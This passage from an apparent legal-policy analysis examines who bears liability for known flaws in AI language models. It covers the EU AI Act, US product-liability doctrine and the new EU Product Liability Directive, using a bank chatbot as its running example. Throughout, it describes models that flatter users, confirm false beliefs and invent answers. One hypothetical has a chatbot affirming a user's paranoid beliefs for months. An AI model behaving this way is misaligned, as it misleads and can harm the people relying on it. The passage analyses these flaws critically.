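The exception also covers only one of the lab's duties. Schnurr points out that the paragraph on written agreements contains no matching exception, so it is unclear whether a supplier that has banned high-risk use must still sign an agreement. The Omnibus, which became law after Schnurr's paper, didn't settle the question. If anything, it strengthened the case for the duty by adding models to the paragraph without adding an exception. Article 53 has no such exception either. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85*, supports a broad reading because it says providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely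 for a "fair sharing of responsibilities", but it allows for exceptions elsewhere in the Act.

A lab may also have good reasons to exclude high-risk use. If it knows that its system is too sycophantic for lending, the most useful thing it can tell a bank is not to use it for that. An exclusion would also lose the lab customers in banking, medicine and recruitment, which should discourage labs from adding one carelessly. The exception therefore weakens the duty but doesn't remove it. It would weaken the duty less if a lab that ruled out high-risk use still had to say which known flaws had led it to do so.

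Even a willing lab may not know that it has duties to a bank. Schnurr finds that the Act doesn't directly require a company to tell the first provider when it modifies a system or changes its purpose. A lab with thousands of API customers can't easily find out for itself, so the bank will usually have to ask. Enforcement is also weak, because the original Act left Article 25 off its main list of breaches that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the Omnibus negotiations that parliamentary officials wanted to make breaches of Article 25 punishable and to extend the duty to model providers.

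### Accountability across the whole chain

Some critics think the Act's categories are the problem. CERRE (2025) argues that the Act barely provides for the cloud and model platforms that now distribute many models, and that AI agents fit neither the high-risk category nor the one for general-purpose models. It calls for "value-chain neutrality" and for companies to cooperate and share more information once products are in use.

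Schnurr's hospital example shows why this might be necessary. One AI system estimates how risky surgery would be for each patient. A second uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor then releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update may not count as a substantial modification, and the other two systems have not changed. But they now receive scores that mean something different from the ones their vendors tested them on, and the alarm may become less reliable.

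A lab could cause the same kind of trouble by making its model less sycophantic. Suppose the bank had found that the model agreed too readily with applicants' estimates of their income, and had added an instruction to treat every estimate with suspicion. If that instruction stayed in place after the lab's improvement, the model might be too harsh on honest applicants. Each change would be sensible on its own, and only someone who tested them together would notice the problem.

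More accountability would also have drawbacks. If every small change required a notice to every company in the chain, labs might delay useful fixes and integrators might ignore the notices. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. His preferred compromise is to leave routine updates alone and consider a periodic check on whether many small ones have added up to a large one. This seems reasonable, although the CERRE series had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would bear the cost of stricter rules.

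The economic models described earlier suggest a different weakness in the Act. Its accuracy requirement for loan scoring falls on the bank, while the lab must supply information and assistance but need not make its model less sycophantic. This is close to the one-sided rule that could backfire in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, though not in Tsoy's. In terms of Teichmann's principles, the Act gives the most duties to the company that controls the use, even if another company has more control over the flaw.

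Schnurr hopes that the Commission's final guidance will assign responsibility to "the actors best placed to manage risk". The bank is best placed to manage the risk from the loan officer's notes, and the lab is best placed to manage the risk from the model's tendency to agree with them. Guidance on Article 25 could at least make clear that a measured rate of sycophancy is a "known limitation".

Any benefit from Article 25 is a year or more away. EDRi believes that the Omnibus as a whole weakens the Act and encourages further lobbying. The EU defends the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have faced high costs without knowing how to comply. The delay also creates a loophole. A loan-scoring system that the bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly.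 The bank may not be able to use it for long, because labs withdraw old models at a few months' notice and switching to a new model could well count as a significant change.

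## How product-safety law has treated known defects in other industries

Courts had to decide who should deal with a known danger long before language models existed. Makers of drugs, pumps and asbestos sold their products to businesses that passed them on to other people, and the final user often knew the least about the danger. Most of the leading cases are American, and courts in different states don't always agree.

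### Remove the danger, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers prefer to remove a danger, then to put a barrier between it and people, and only then to tell people to be careful. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks five kinds of measure by general effectiveness in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. The table applies this ranking to the bank's chatbot.

| Level | In a factory | For a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs | Who acts |
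|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Retrain the model so that it stops agreeing | Lab |
| Substitution | Use a safer chemical | Answer fee questions with a fixed, approved text | Bank |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Turn the customer's claim into a neutral question | Bank |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and put up signs | Add staff review and a notice under the chat window | Bank |
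| Protective equipment | Wear a mask | Check the answer against the fee schedule | Customer |

The lower levels depend on people doing the right thing every time. The higher levels are also easiest to apply early. Southern Utah University's *Hierarchy of Controls* notes that eliminating a hazard may be simple at the design stage but can require major changes later, so a lab has reason to look for flattery before releasing a model. But the hierarchy ranks controls by how well they work, not by how hard they are to apply, and the top level isn't always available. The lab can't train a model on a fee rule that the bank will write next year, so the bank's safeguards may be the best option for preventing guesses about fees.

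American product liability law has a similar order of preference. Its main summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998 and which courts may follow or reject. A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. According to the text reproduced in NYU Law course notes, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and dangerous designs, quotes the Restatement's comment that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a maker can reasonably design a risk out, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If no safer design is reasonable, good warnings are normally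 enough.

The previous Restatement was more lenient toward manufacturers. It let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product was not defective if it was safe when used as the warning instructed. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Do Warnings Make a Product Safe?*, the law now prefers safer design to warnings because people do not always follow warnings. The experiments on chatbot labels suggest another reason, since people can take a warning seriously and still be swayed.

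In the earlier example of 5,000 integrators, retraining prevented far more harm from sycophancy than it cost, so it would be a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design. Making answers shorter by default would not be, because it cost more overall than letting each integrator ask for brevity. To judge a fix for guessing, a court would have to count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones prevented. For example, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree may suit a bank but not a quiz app.

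A plaintiff has to show less to claim failure to warn than to claim a defective design. Aaron Twerski and James Henderson, who helped to write the 1998 Restatement, call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress". They complain that such claims can reach a jury on rhetoric alone. A plaintiff can always say that a warning should have been stronger, whereas a plaintiff who challenges a design has to show a better one.

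Failure-to-warn law helps with the problem, described earlier, that a lab can keep a flaw "unknown" by not measuring it. In most US states, a manufacturer must warn about dangers it knew or should have known about. California's standard, which its Supreme Court restated in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), covers risks that are "known or knowable" in light of the available science. Published methods for measuring sycophancy and poor calibration make both flaws knowable, whether or not a particular lab has used them.

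### When a supplier answers for the finished product

The *component parts* doctrine protects a company that supplies a sound part for someone else's product. The supplier is liable only if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product and that integration made the product defective. The reasoning is that a company selling valves or silicone can't track every product that contains them.

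*O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), a leading case from the Supreme Court of California, concerned valves and pumps that two companies sold to the US Navy during the Second World War. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs on an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, breathed asbestos dust and died of a cancer it causes. The equipment had originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced them with other companies' seals and wrapped the equipment in other companies' insulation. The court held that the companies were not liable, because they had not supplied the asbestos that harmed O'Neil and their equipment didn't need asbestos to work.

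The US Supreme Court reached a different result in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships whose pumps, blowers and turbines required asbestos insulation or parts. The makers had delivered much of the equipment as "bare metal", and the Navy had added the asbestos. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a maker must warn if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realise this. The Court limited this test to maritime law and sent the case back for a lower court to apply it.

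Both sides in the case drew on Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. The majority argued that the maker of a pump often understands the combined product better than the maker of a part. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that the company that makes the dangerous part is best placed to warn about it, and that sharing the duty would weaken its incentive to do so. He asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. The dispute shows that the principle is of little help in assigning responsibility when nobody has measured the costs.

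A model that flatters users before anyone adds anything to it is an easier case, because the flaw is in the component itself. Even the dissenters agreed that makers must warn of known dangers in what they supply. Courts can also examine a supplier's design. In a case against the airbag manufacturer Autoliv, a California court weighed the component's risks and alternative designs because the alleged defect was in the component, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability*.

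The doctrine gives the lab a better defence for a wrong answer about fees. If the bank uploads last year's fee schedule and the model repeats it accurately, the bank's addition caused the harm. Responsibility for the midnight balance check is shared, because the lab trained the model to fill gaps and the bank left one. In the verbosity case, the model works and the bank only has to adjust it. A lab whose engineers helped the bank design the chatbot would have less protection in all three cases, because it would have taken part in the integration.

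California also has a *bulk supplier* rule for raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric*, which the Supreme Court of California discusses in *Webb*, a company that supplied silicone for breast implants had no duty to warn patients because the material wasn't inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, manufacturing changed the material substantially, and the supplier had a limited role. A rented model doesn't fit the third condition well, because adding a system prompt and a fee schedule doesn't change its weights.

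### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a drug manufacturer normally has to warn the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton*, a 2012 Supreme Court of Texas case, a doctor had prescribed Remicade for Patricia Hamilton's Crohn's disease. During the first infusion, a nurse showed her a video from Centocor, the manufacturer, that mentioned some side effects but not a lupus-like syndrome that she later said the drug had caused.

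A jury sided with Hamilton and the trial court awarded about $4.6 million. The Texas court threw out the award. Centocor had warned the doctors about the syndrome in its package insert, and there was no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed their prescriptions. The court also refused to make an exception for advertising aimed at patients, although Mondaq's *Direct to Consumer Advertising and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* notes that the court did not rule out exceptions in future cases.

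The Supreme Court of California has since made it easier for patients to prove that a missing warning caused their injuries. *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024) concerned a device for electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression. The court held that a patient can show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person would then have refused the treatment, even knowing that the doctor still recommended it. The patient need not prove that the doctor would have decided differently.

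The doctrine relies on doctors understanding the technical information, knowing the patient, and making a judgment before each prescription. The bank's software team may understand the model fairly well, but nobody at the bank sees an answer before the customer does, and a lab's own chatbot has no intermediary. The doctrine would fit much better where a qualified adviser reviews every recommendation, as Anthropic's usage policy requires for personal investment advice. The lab could then reasonably direct its warnings about flattery and guessing to the adviser, who could also cut the padding.

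### Who is responsible for the label

A manufacturer has to give intermediaries an adequate warning and keep it adequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), also a US Supreme Court case, a physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan into Diana Levine's vein by a method known as IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about the drug entering an artery but not specifically about IV push. Giving the drug through a drip would have removed almost all of the risk.

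Wyeth argued that federal regulators had approved the label. The Court ruled 6–3 that approval did not block the claim, because a drug manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and Wyeth could have analysed them and strengthened the label without waiting for permission. The jury held Wyeth responsible even though there was evidence that the physician assistant gave too large a dose and carried on after Levine complained of pain. It set damages at $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for Levine's settlement with the clinic and the physician assistant.

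The warning "This model may hallucinate" resembles Wyeth's warning about arteries. It is true, but it doesn't identify the circumstances that make harm likely or the safer method. A more useful model card would tell integrators that the model often invents rules when the answer is missing from their documents, and would include a tested instruction for preventing this. The case also suggests that a lab should revise its card as reports accumulate. If twenty banks each have one complaint, each bank may see an isolated mistake, and only the lab can see a pattern across them.

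Longer system cards are not necessarily better. The dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court case *DeVries* warned that every extra item in a warning makes the others easier to miss. An integrator searching a 200-page system card has the same problem.

### Users who should already know

A manufacturer doesn't have to warn trained people about dangers that are common knowledge in their trade. The leading California case on this "sophisticated user" defence is *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), in which a certified air-conditioning technician sued over exposure to a common refrigerant. He lost because technicians with that training could be expected to know the risk. The defence applies even if the injured person didn't know of the danger, as long as someone with their training should have known.

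The defence becomes harder to use when the knowledgeable buyer passes the product on. In the 1970s William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled asbestos-cement pipe made by Johns-Manville, and he later developed cancer. Johns-Manville probably knew more about asbestos than any other company in the country. Special Electric, which had brokered sales of asbestos to Johns-Manville, argued that it did not need to warn such an expert. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and 33% to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, but an appeal court reversed that ruling and the Supreme Court of California upheld the reversal. HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* explains that Special Electric had not established that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn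 people like Webb.

Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could warn users itself. The court noted that a buyer may not pass on a warning that would make its product less attractive. A bank has that motive, since few banks would want to tell customers that their assistant tends to agree with them.

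The defence succeeded in a case about ski bindings. The manufacturer knew that its bindings didn't release properly with certain untreated boots, and it told a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots. This was enough for the shop to solve the problem, and a court held that the manufacturer didn't also have to warn each skier. An AI lab comes close to this if it gives an integrator a failure rate and a tested prompt, but not if it only mentions the flaw.

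By 2026 any software team should know that models guess, and anyone can see that an answer is long. A lab would therefore have a fair defence if a bank complained that nobody had mentioned either flaw. Its defence would be weaker if it hadn't mentioned that its new version was twice as sycophantic as the old one, because software teams wouldn't generally know that. These defences apply only to claims of failure to warn, and don't excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have improved.

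### Changes and misuse after the sale

Manufacturers often argue that the customer altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a 17-year-old employee injured a hand by reaching through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the company's alteration had made a safely designed machine dangerous. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about such a change.

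If the bank fine-tunes its model to sound warmer and the model becomes more sycophantic, *Robinson* would help the lab defend against a design claim, because the bank made the change. *Liriano* suggests that the lab should still warn customers, because experiments have shown that warmth training can have this effect. *DeVries* favors the lab, since the model works without a warm persona and the Court refused to make manufacturers warn about every foreseeable combination. *Liriano* seems the closer comparison, because the blade was part of the manufacturer's own grinder, just as the tendency to agree is part of the lab's model, whereas the asbestos in *DeVries* came from another company.

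A customer may also ignore instructions. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998), in which a man saw a prominent warning against fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim and did it anyway. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. Other manufacturers already used a design less likely to explode, and the Supreme Court of Texas upheld the award of compensation against the tyre's manufacturer.

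Misuse does sometimes defeat a claim. In Compliance Magazine quotes Professor Owen, who wrote a standard textbook. He would normally refuse compensation to someone who ignored a warning if the danger was evident, ignoring the warning was a substantial cause of the harm, and the manufacturer had no simple way to remove the danger through design. A lawyer who files invented citations without looking them up in a database fits this description fairly well. The bank's customer doesn't, because telling a chatbot something mistaken is an ordinary way to use it, and an answer that confirms the mistake gives no sign of danger.

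### Takata's airbag inflators

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbags to most of the world's large carmakers. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can deteriorate over years of heat and humidity. The propellant may then burn too fast and burst the inflator's metal case, throwing fragments at the people in the car. At least 28 people have died this way in the United States.

Takata knew its airbag inflators were defective before carmakers or drivers did. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that, from about 2000, it had given carmakers false test results that hid failures. The carmakers relied on those results but later had evidence of their own. Honda learned of a ruptured inflator in 2004 and began its first recall in 2008. Drivers usually found out from a recall notice and could not inspect an inflator themselves.

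Carmakers organised free repairs through their dealers for about 67 million inflators in the United States. Some early replacements contained the same propellant and had to be replaced again. Takata agreed in its plea deal to pay $1 billion: a $25 million fine, $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. Takata filed for bankruptcy the same year. Carmakers bore much of the remaining cost and paid more than $1 billion to settle owners' claims for financial losses.

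The component parts doctrine does little to protect a supplier in Takata's position, because the part itself was defective. It doesn't protect the carmaker either, which in California is strictly liable for a defective component that another company supplied. An injured driver can therefore claim against the carmaker, which can then pursue its supplier. The bank's customer would want the same arrangement. But the carmakers did not recover all their losses from Takata, because it ran out of money. The bank would also fall short, even if the lab could pay in full, because their contract limits the lab's liability to a year's fees.

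The Takata case shows what happens when buyers can't test a part themselves and have to trust the supplier's figures. The comparison with AI labs doesn't extend to Takata's fraud, because the labs voluntarily disclose some of their models' flaws.

### Boeing's software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157.

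In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS. One of them had discovered in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the regulator believed. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals, so airlines couldn't train for it. In 2017 Boeing also found that an alert meant to show when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in a later software update and didn't tell the airlines.

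After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and began work on a redesign, while the aircraft kept flying. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the system, as that procedure required, but couldn't move the tail surface by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators grounded the fleet only after this second crash, for 20 months in the United States. The redesigned software compares two sensors and can't repeatedly override the pilot. The 2021 agreement required Boeing to pay $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of those who died and a penalty of $243.6 million.

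Boeing relied on a warning for more than four months while a better design was possible. The warning failed even though it went to trained pilots with alarms sounding around them, and a bank customer has neither the training nor the alarms. The stakes are far lower for the bank customer, and a lab that withdrew a model because it flattered users would deprive many people of something useful. But Boeing's case also makes it hard to argue that software is too different from machinery for these principles to apply.

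### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a tyre, a model has many uses, from writing poems to explaining bank fees. A lab can't foresee them all, and courts have been reluctant to make suppliers try. People also want different things. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) argues that personal autonomy and consumer choice sometimes outweigh safety, since people may prefer a cheaper but less safe product. Some users may likewise prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

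This is a good argument about length and tone. It is less persuasive about agreement with false beliefs, which harms people in much the same way whatever the subject, so the lab can reduce it without imagining each use. Many users also don't notice flattery, so they can't be said to have chosen it.

Under the Restatement, courts judge a product as it was at the time of sale, but a rented model may change a month later, which could leave a court unsure which version to examine. The lab also has less excuse than a manufacturer for leaving a known defect unfixed, because it can correct a rented model for every customer by replacing it on its own servers. Carmakers had to bring millions of cars into garages, and some owners never came. Downloaded weights are more like cars that have left the factory, because the lab can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

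Nobody, including the developer, can fully inspect an AI model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why such a system makes the choices it does. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes him to explain why AI may not fit the usual analysis of design defects. It is hard to say what a better design would have changed if no programmer wrote the code that caused the fault.

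Supporters of product liability, such as Sharkey, reply that a court needn't trace how a model produced an answer. Levine didn't establish whether the needle had pierced the artery or the drug had leaked into it from the vein, but won because a known alternative would have prevented the injury. For a model, the alternative could be a training method that makes flattery rarer on the same test without harming the model's other abilities. The results of Mytsyk and colleagues' training method are the kind of evidence a claimant would need, though the large amount of computing it requires would count against it.

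Product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to their property. Most harm from these flaws is lost money, wasted time or a bad decision, and the bank's customer lost only £10. A court that followed the traditional rule would probably reject the customer's claim without considering whether the design was defective. Some pending chatbot suits allege deaths and psychological injury, and new statutes extend product liability to software, but neither would help a customer who paid an avoidable fee very much.

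People who think the comparison holds can point out that other branches of law cover financial loss. Carmakers that used Takata airbags paid owners whose airbags had never burst, because those owners said they had overpaid for their cars. Consumer protection and contract law might treat a misleading chatbot in a similar way. The engineers' order of preference also doesn't depend on physical injury. If the lab can easily make a model less likely to confirm a customer's mistake, telling the customer to be careful is a poor alternative, even when the customer would lose only £10.

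## New liability laws that treat AI as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software and AI systems count as products. Member states must make manufacturers pay for certain harms that their defective products cause, even if the manufacturer took every care. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It helps people who become ill because of a chatbot much more than those who lose money, so the bank's customer could not use it to recover the £10 fee.

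Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on a company's servers. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name. A lab that only rents out a model probably counts as the manufacturer of a component, which can be intangible.

The 1985 law still applies to products that were already on the market when the new directive starts to apply. A chatbot released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules until someone modifies it substantially, for example by replacing its model with a riskier one. The directive then treats it as a new product.

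Courts have yet to rule on whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers. A lab might argue that it doesn't, because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court used similar reasoning when it held that a newspaper was not a defective product, even though a column in it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But a chatbot generates advice rather than only carrying it as a newspaper does, and a claimant could complain about the software's tendency to flatter rather than about one answer. Since the directive lists AI systems as products, the better reading seems to be that it applies.

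### What makes a chatbot defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses and its intended users. A companion app for lonely teenagers would have to meet higher safety expectations than a tool that summarises contracts. A chatbot isn't defective just because its answers are too long, since that doesn't make it unsafe.

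Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A company can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice under the chat window or a long system card would not be enough. A better product also doesn't prove that an older one was defective, so a lab can release a model that flatters users less without conceding that its predecessor was unsafe.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter. The defence would seldom help with sycophancy, because published tests can detect it. Some countries don't offer this defence. The law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives Finland as an example.

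Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after they release it, for as long as they can supply updates. If a lab's update makes a rented model more flattering, the lab can't defend itself by arguing that the model was safe before the update. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, although the directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates. The recitals discuss this mainly for security holes, so it is uncertain whether a lab would be liable for failing to retrain a flattering model. If a business has downloaded a model and ignores a safer version, the lab has a good defence.

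### Which losses count

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A psychological illness that a doctor has diagnosed | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| Lost wages and therapy costs from that illness | Yes | They result from a covered injury |
| Distress without a medical condition | No | The injury must be medically recognised |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes by mistake | Yes, unless they are free to restore | The directive covers loss of private data |
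| Business records that the agent deletes | No | The directive excludes data used for work |
| A bank fee or a bad investment | No | It is a purely financial loss |
| An hour spent reading padding | No | It is neither an injury nor damage to property or data |
| A loan refusal that discriminates | No | Discrimination alone is excluded |

Psychological harm must affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A flattering chatbot might cause such harm by confirming a user's false and frightening beliefs for months, as in the conversations Chandra and colleagues set out to explain. The user would still need to link the illness to the chatbot.

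Someone who invests and loses their savings because a chatbot praised their business plan can't recover the money under the directive. If the loss led to diagnosed depression, they might recover the cost of therapy, but they would have to prove a longer chain of causes.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the bank can't use it to recover its own losses from the lab. But individuals can now claim for property damage of any size, because the directive removes the old €500 threshold (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

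The directive excludes financial losses, leaving them to contract law, consumer law and ordinary negligence claims. One argument for this is that a popular chatbot could give millions of people poor advice about money, and its maker would struggle to insure against all the resulting losses. But financial losses are probably the most common kind caused by chatbots' flattery and guessing.

### Getting evidence from the companies

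Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. A chat transcript and a medical report might be enough for this. The claimant could then request the lab's sycophancy tests and the complaints it had received. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can restrict who sees trade secrets. Reed Smith warns companies that in many EU countries advice from in-house lawyers is not protected from disclosure.

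The court presumes that the product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if defects of that type typically cause that kind of harm.

The most useful presumption for chatbot users applies when a case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but a lab with no test results would have little evidence to do so, which gives labs a reason to measure their models' flaws.

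### How the lab and the integrator share liability

If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the manufacturers of the component and the product are *jointly and severally* liable, which means the injured person can collect the full amount from either. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, a step known as *recourse*.

The maker of a component has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. In an invented example, a German start-up sells a wellbeing app that uses a model from an American lab. The start-up's system prompt tells the model always to take the user's side. A user comes to suspect that colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot agrees for three months. A doctor diagnoses the user with a delusional disorder, and treatment and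 lost wages total €30,000.

The user sues both companies, and the court orders them to disclose their tests. The model endorsed paranoid beliefs in 5% of test conversations with an ordinary prompt and in 40% with the start-up's prompt. The lab would argue that the prompt caused the defect. The start-up would reply that a model is unsafe if one predictable sentence in a prompt can raise the rate that much. The court would also have to consider whether the user would have become ill anyway.

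If the court finds both companies liable and assigns €18,000 to the start-up and €12,000 to the lab, the final split still depends on their contract and on whether each can pay. The figures below assume that the contract caps the lab's liability at one year's fees (€5,000) and that the cap is enforceable under national law.

| What happens | Start-up bears | Lab bears |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up pays the user and seeks recourse | €25,000 | €5,000 |
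| The lab pays the user and seeks recourse | €18,000 | €12,000 |
| The lab pays, and the contract makes the start-up cover the whole claim | €30,000 | €0 |
| The start-up has only €4,000, so the lab pays the rest | €4,000 | €26,000 |

The user gets €30,000 in every case, because the directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's claim. That ban doesn't cover agreements between the lab and the integrator, so the lab's standard terms could still pass most of the cost to an integrator that can afford it. But the lab has to pay when the integrator can't, which gives it a reason to look more closely at small customers with risky products. This partly solves the judgment-proof problem described earlier.

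Under the directive, a company that builds someone else's software into its product can agree not to seek recourse against the software's maker, if that maker is a small business. German courts may let large labs use such waivers too, though the bank might argue that the directive's rule excludes them. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Germany's draft omitted the rule as unnecessary because contract law already dealt with the matter.

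A company that retrains a model can also become liable as a manufacturer, if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. For an ordinary chatbot, a modification is probably substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. This test suits sycophancy better than the computing threshold in the Commission's AI Act guidelines, because even a small amount of training for warmth could count as substantial. The original lab may also remain liable if it authorised the change, as it arguably does when it sells a fine-tuning service.

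### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. The table shows Reed Smith's count from August 2026, with later changes in Germany and Austria.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft published | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
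| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German parliament scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that month (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky).

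People generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country hasn't adopted. Until Ireland acts, a user in Dublin may have a weaker claim than a user in Berlin who was harmed by the same app.

National versions also differ, although the directive allows little variation. Freeman and colleagues found that the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. If the final law is the same, a user without a formal diagnosis might have a better chance of compensation there. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for technically difficult cases. Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits these differences.

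### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims that a company was at fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the company's fault had caused an AI system's output. This could have helped some people with purely financial losses, where national law allows compensation for such losses.

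The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

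Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. The comparison with a charger is also weak, because the kind of law that now covers AI already covers exploding chargers. The remaining gap is mostly financial harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses that withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain.

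### American bills and state laws

The United States has no federal law like the EU directive. The closest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025.

| Measure | Status | Who is answerable | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal bill, not passed | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Defective design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties |
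| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Developers | Failing to take reasonable steps against major harm |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Passed in 2024, later delayed and reopened | Developers and deployers | Discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No new claim, but they can't blame the AI's autonomy |
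| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Missing disclosures and safeguards |

The AI LEAD Act is with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though senators could reintroduce it.

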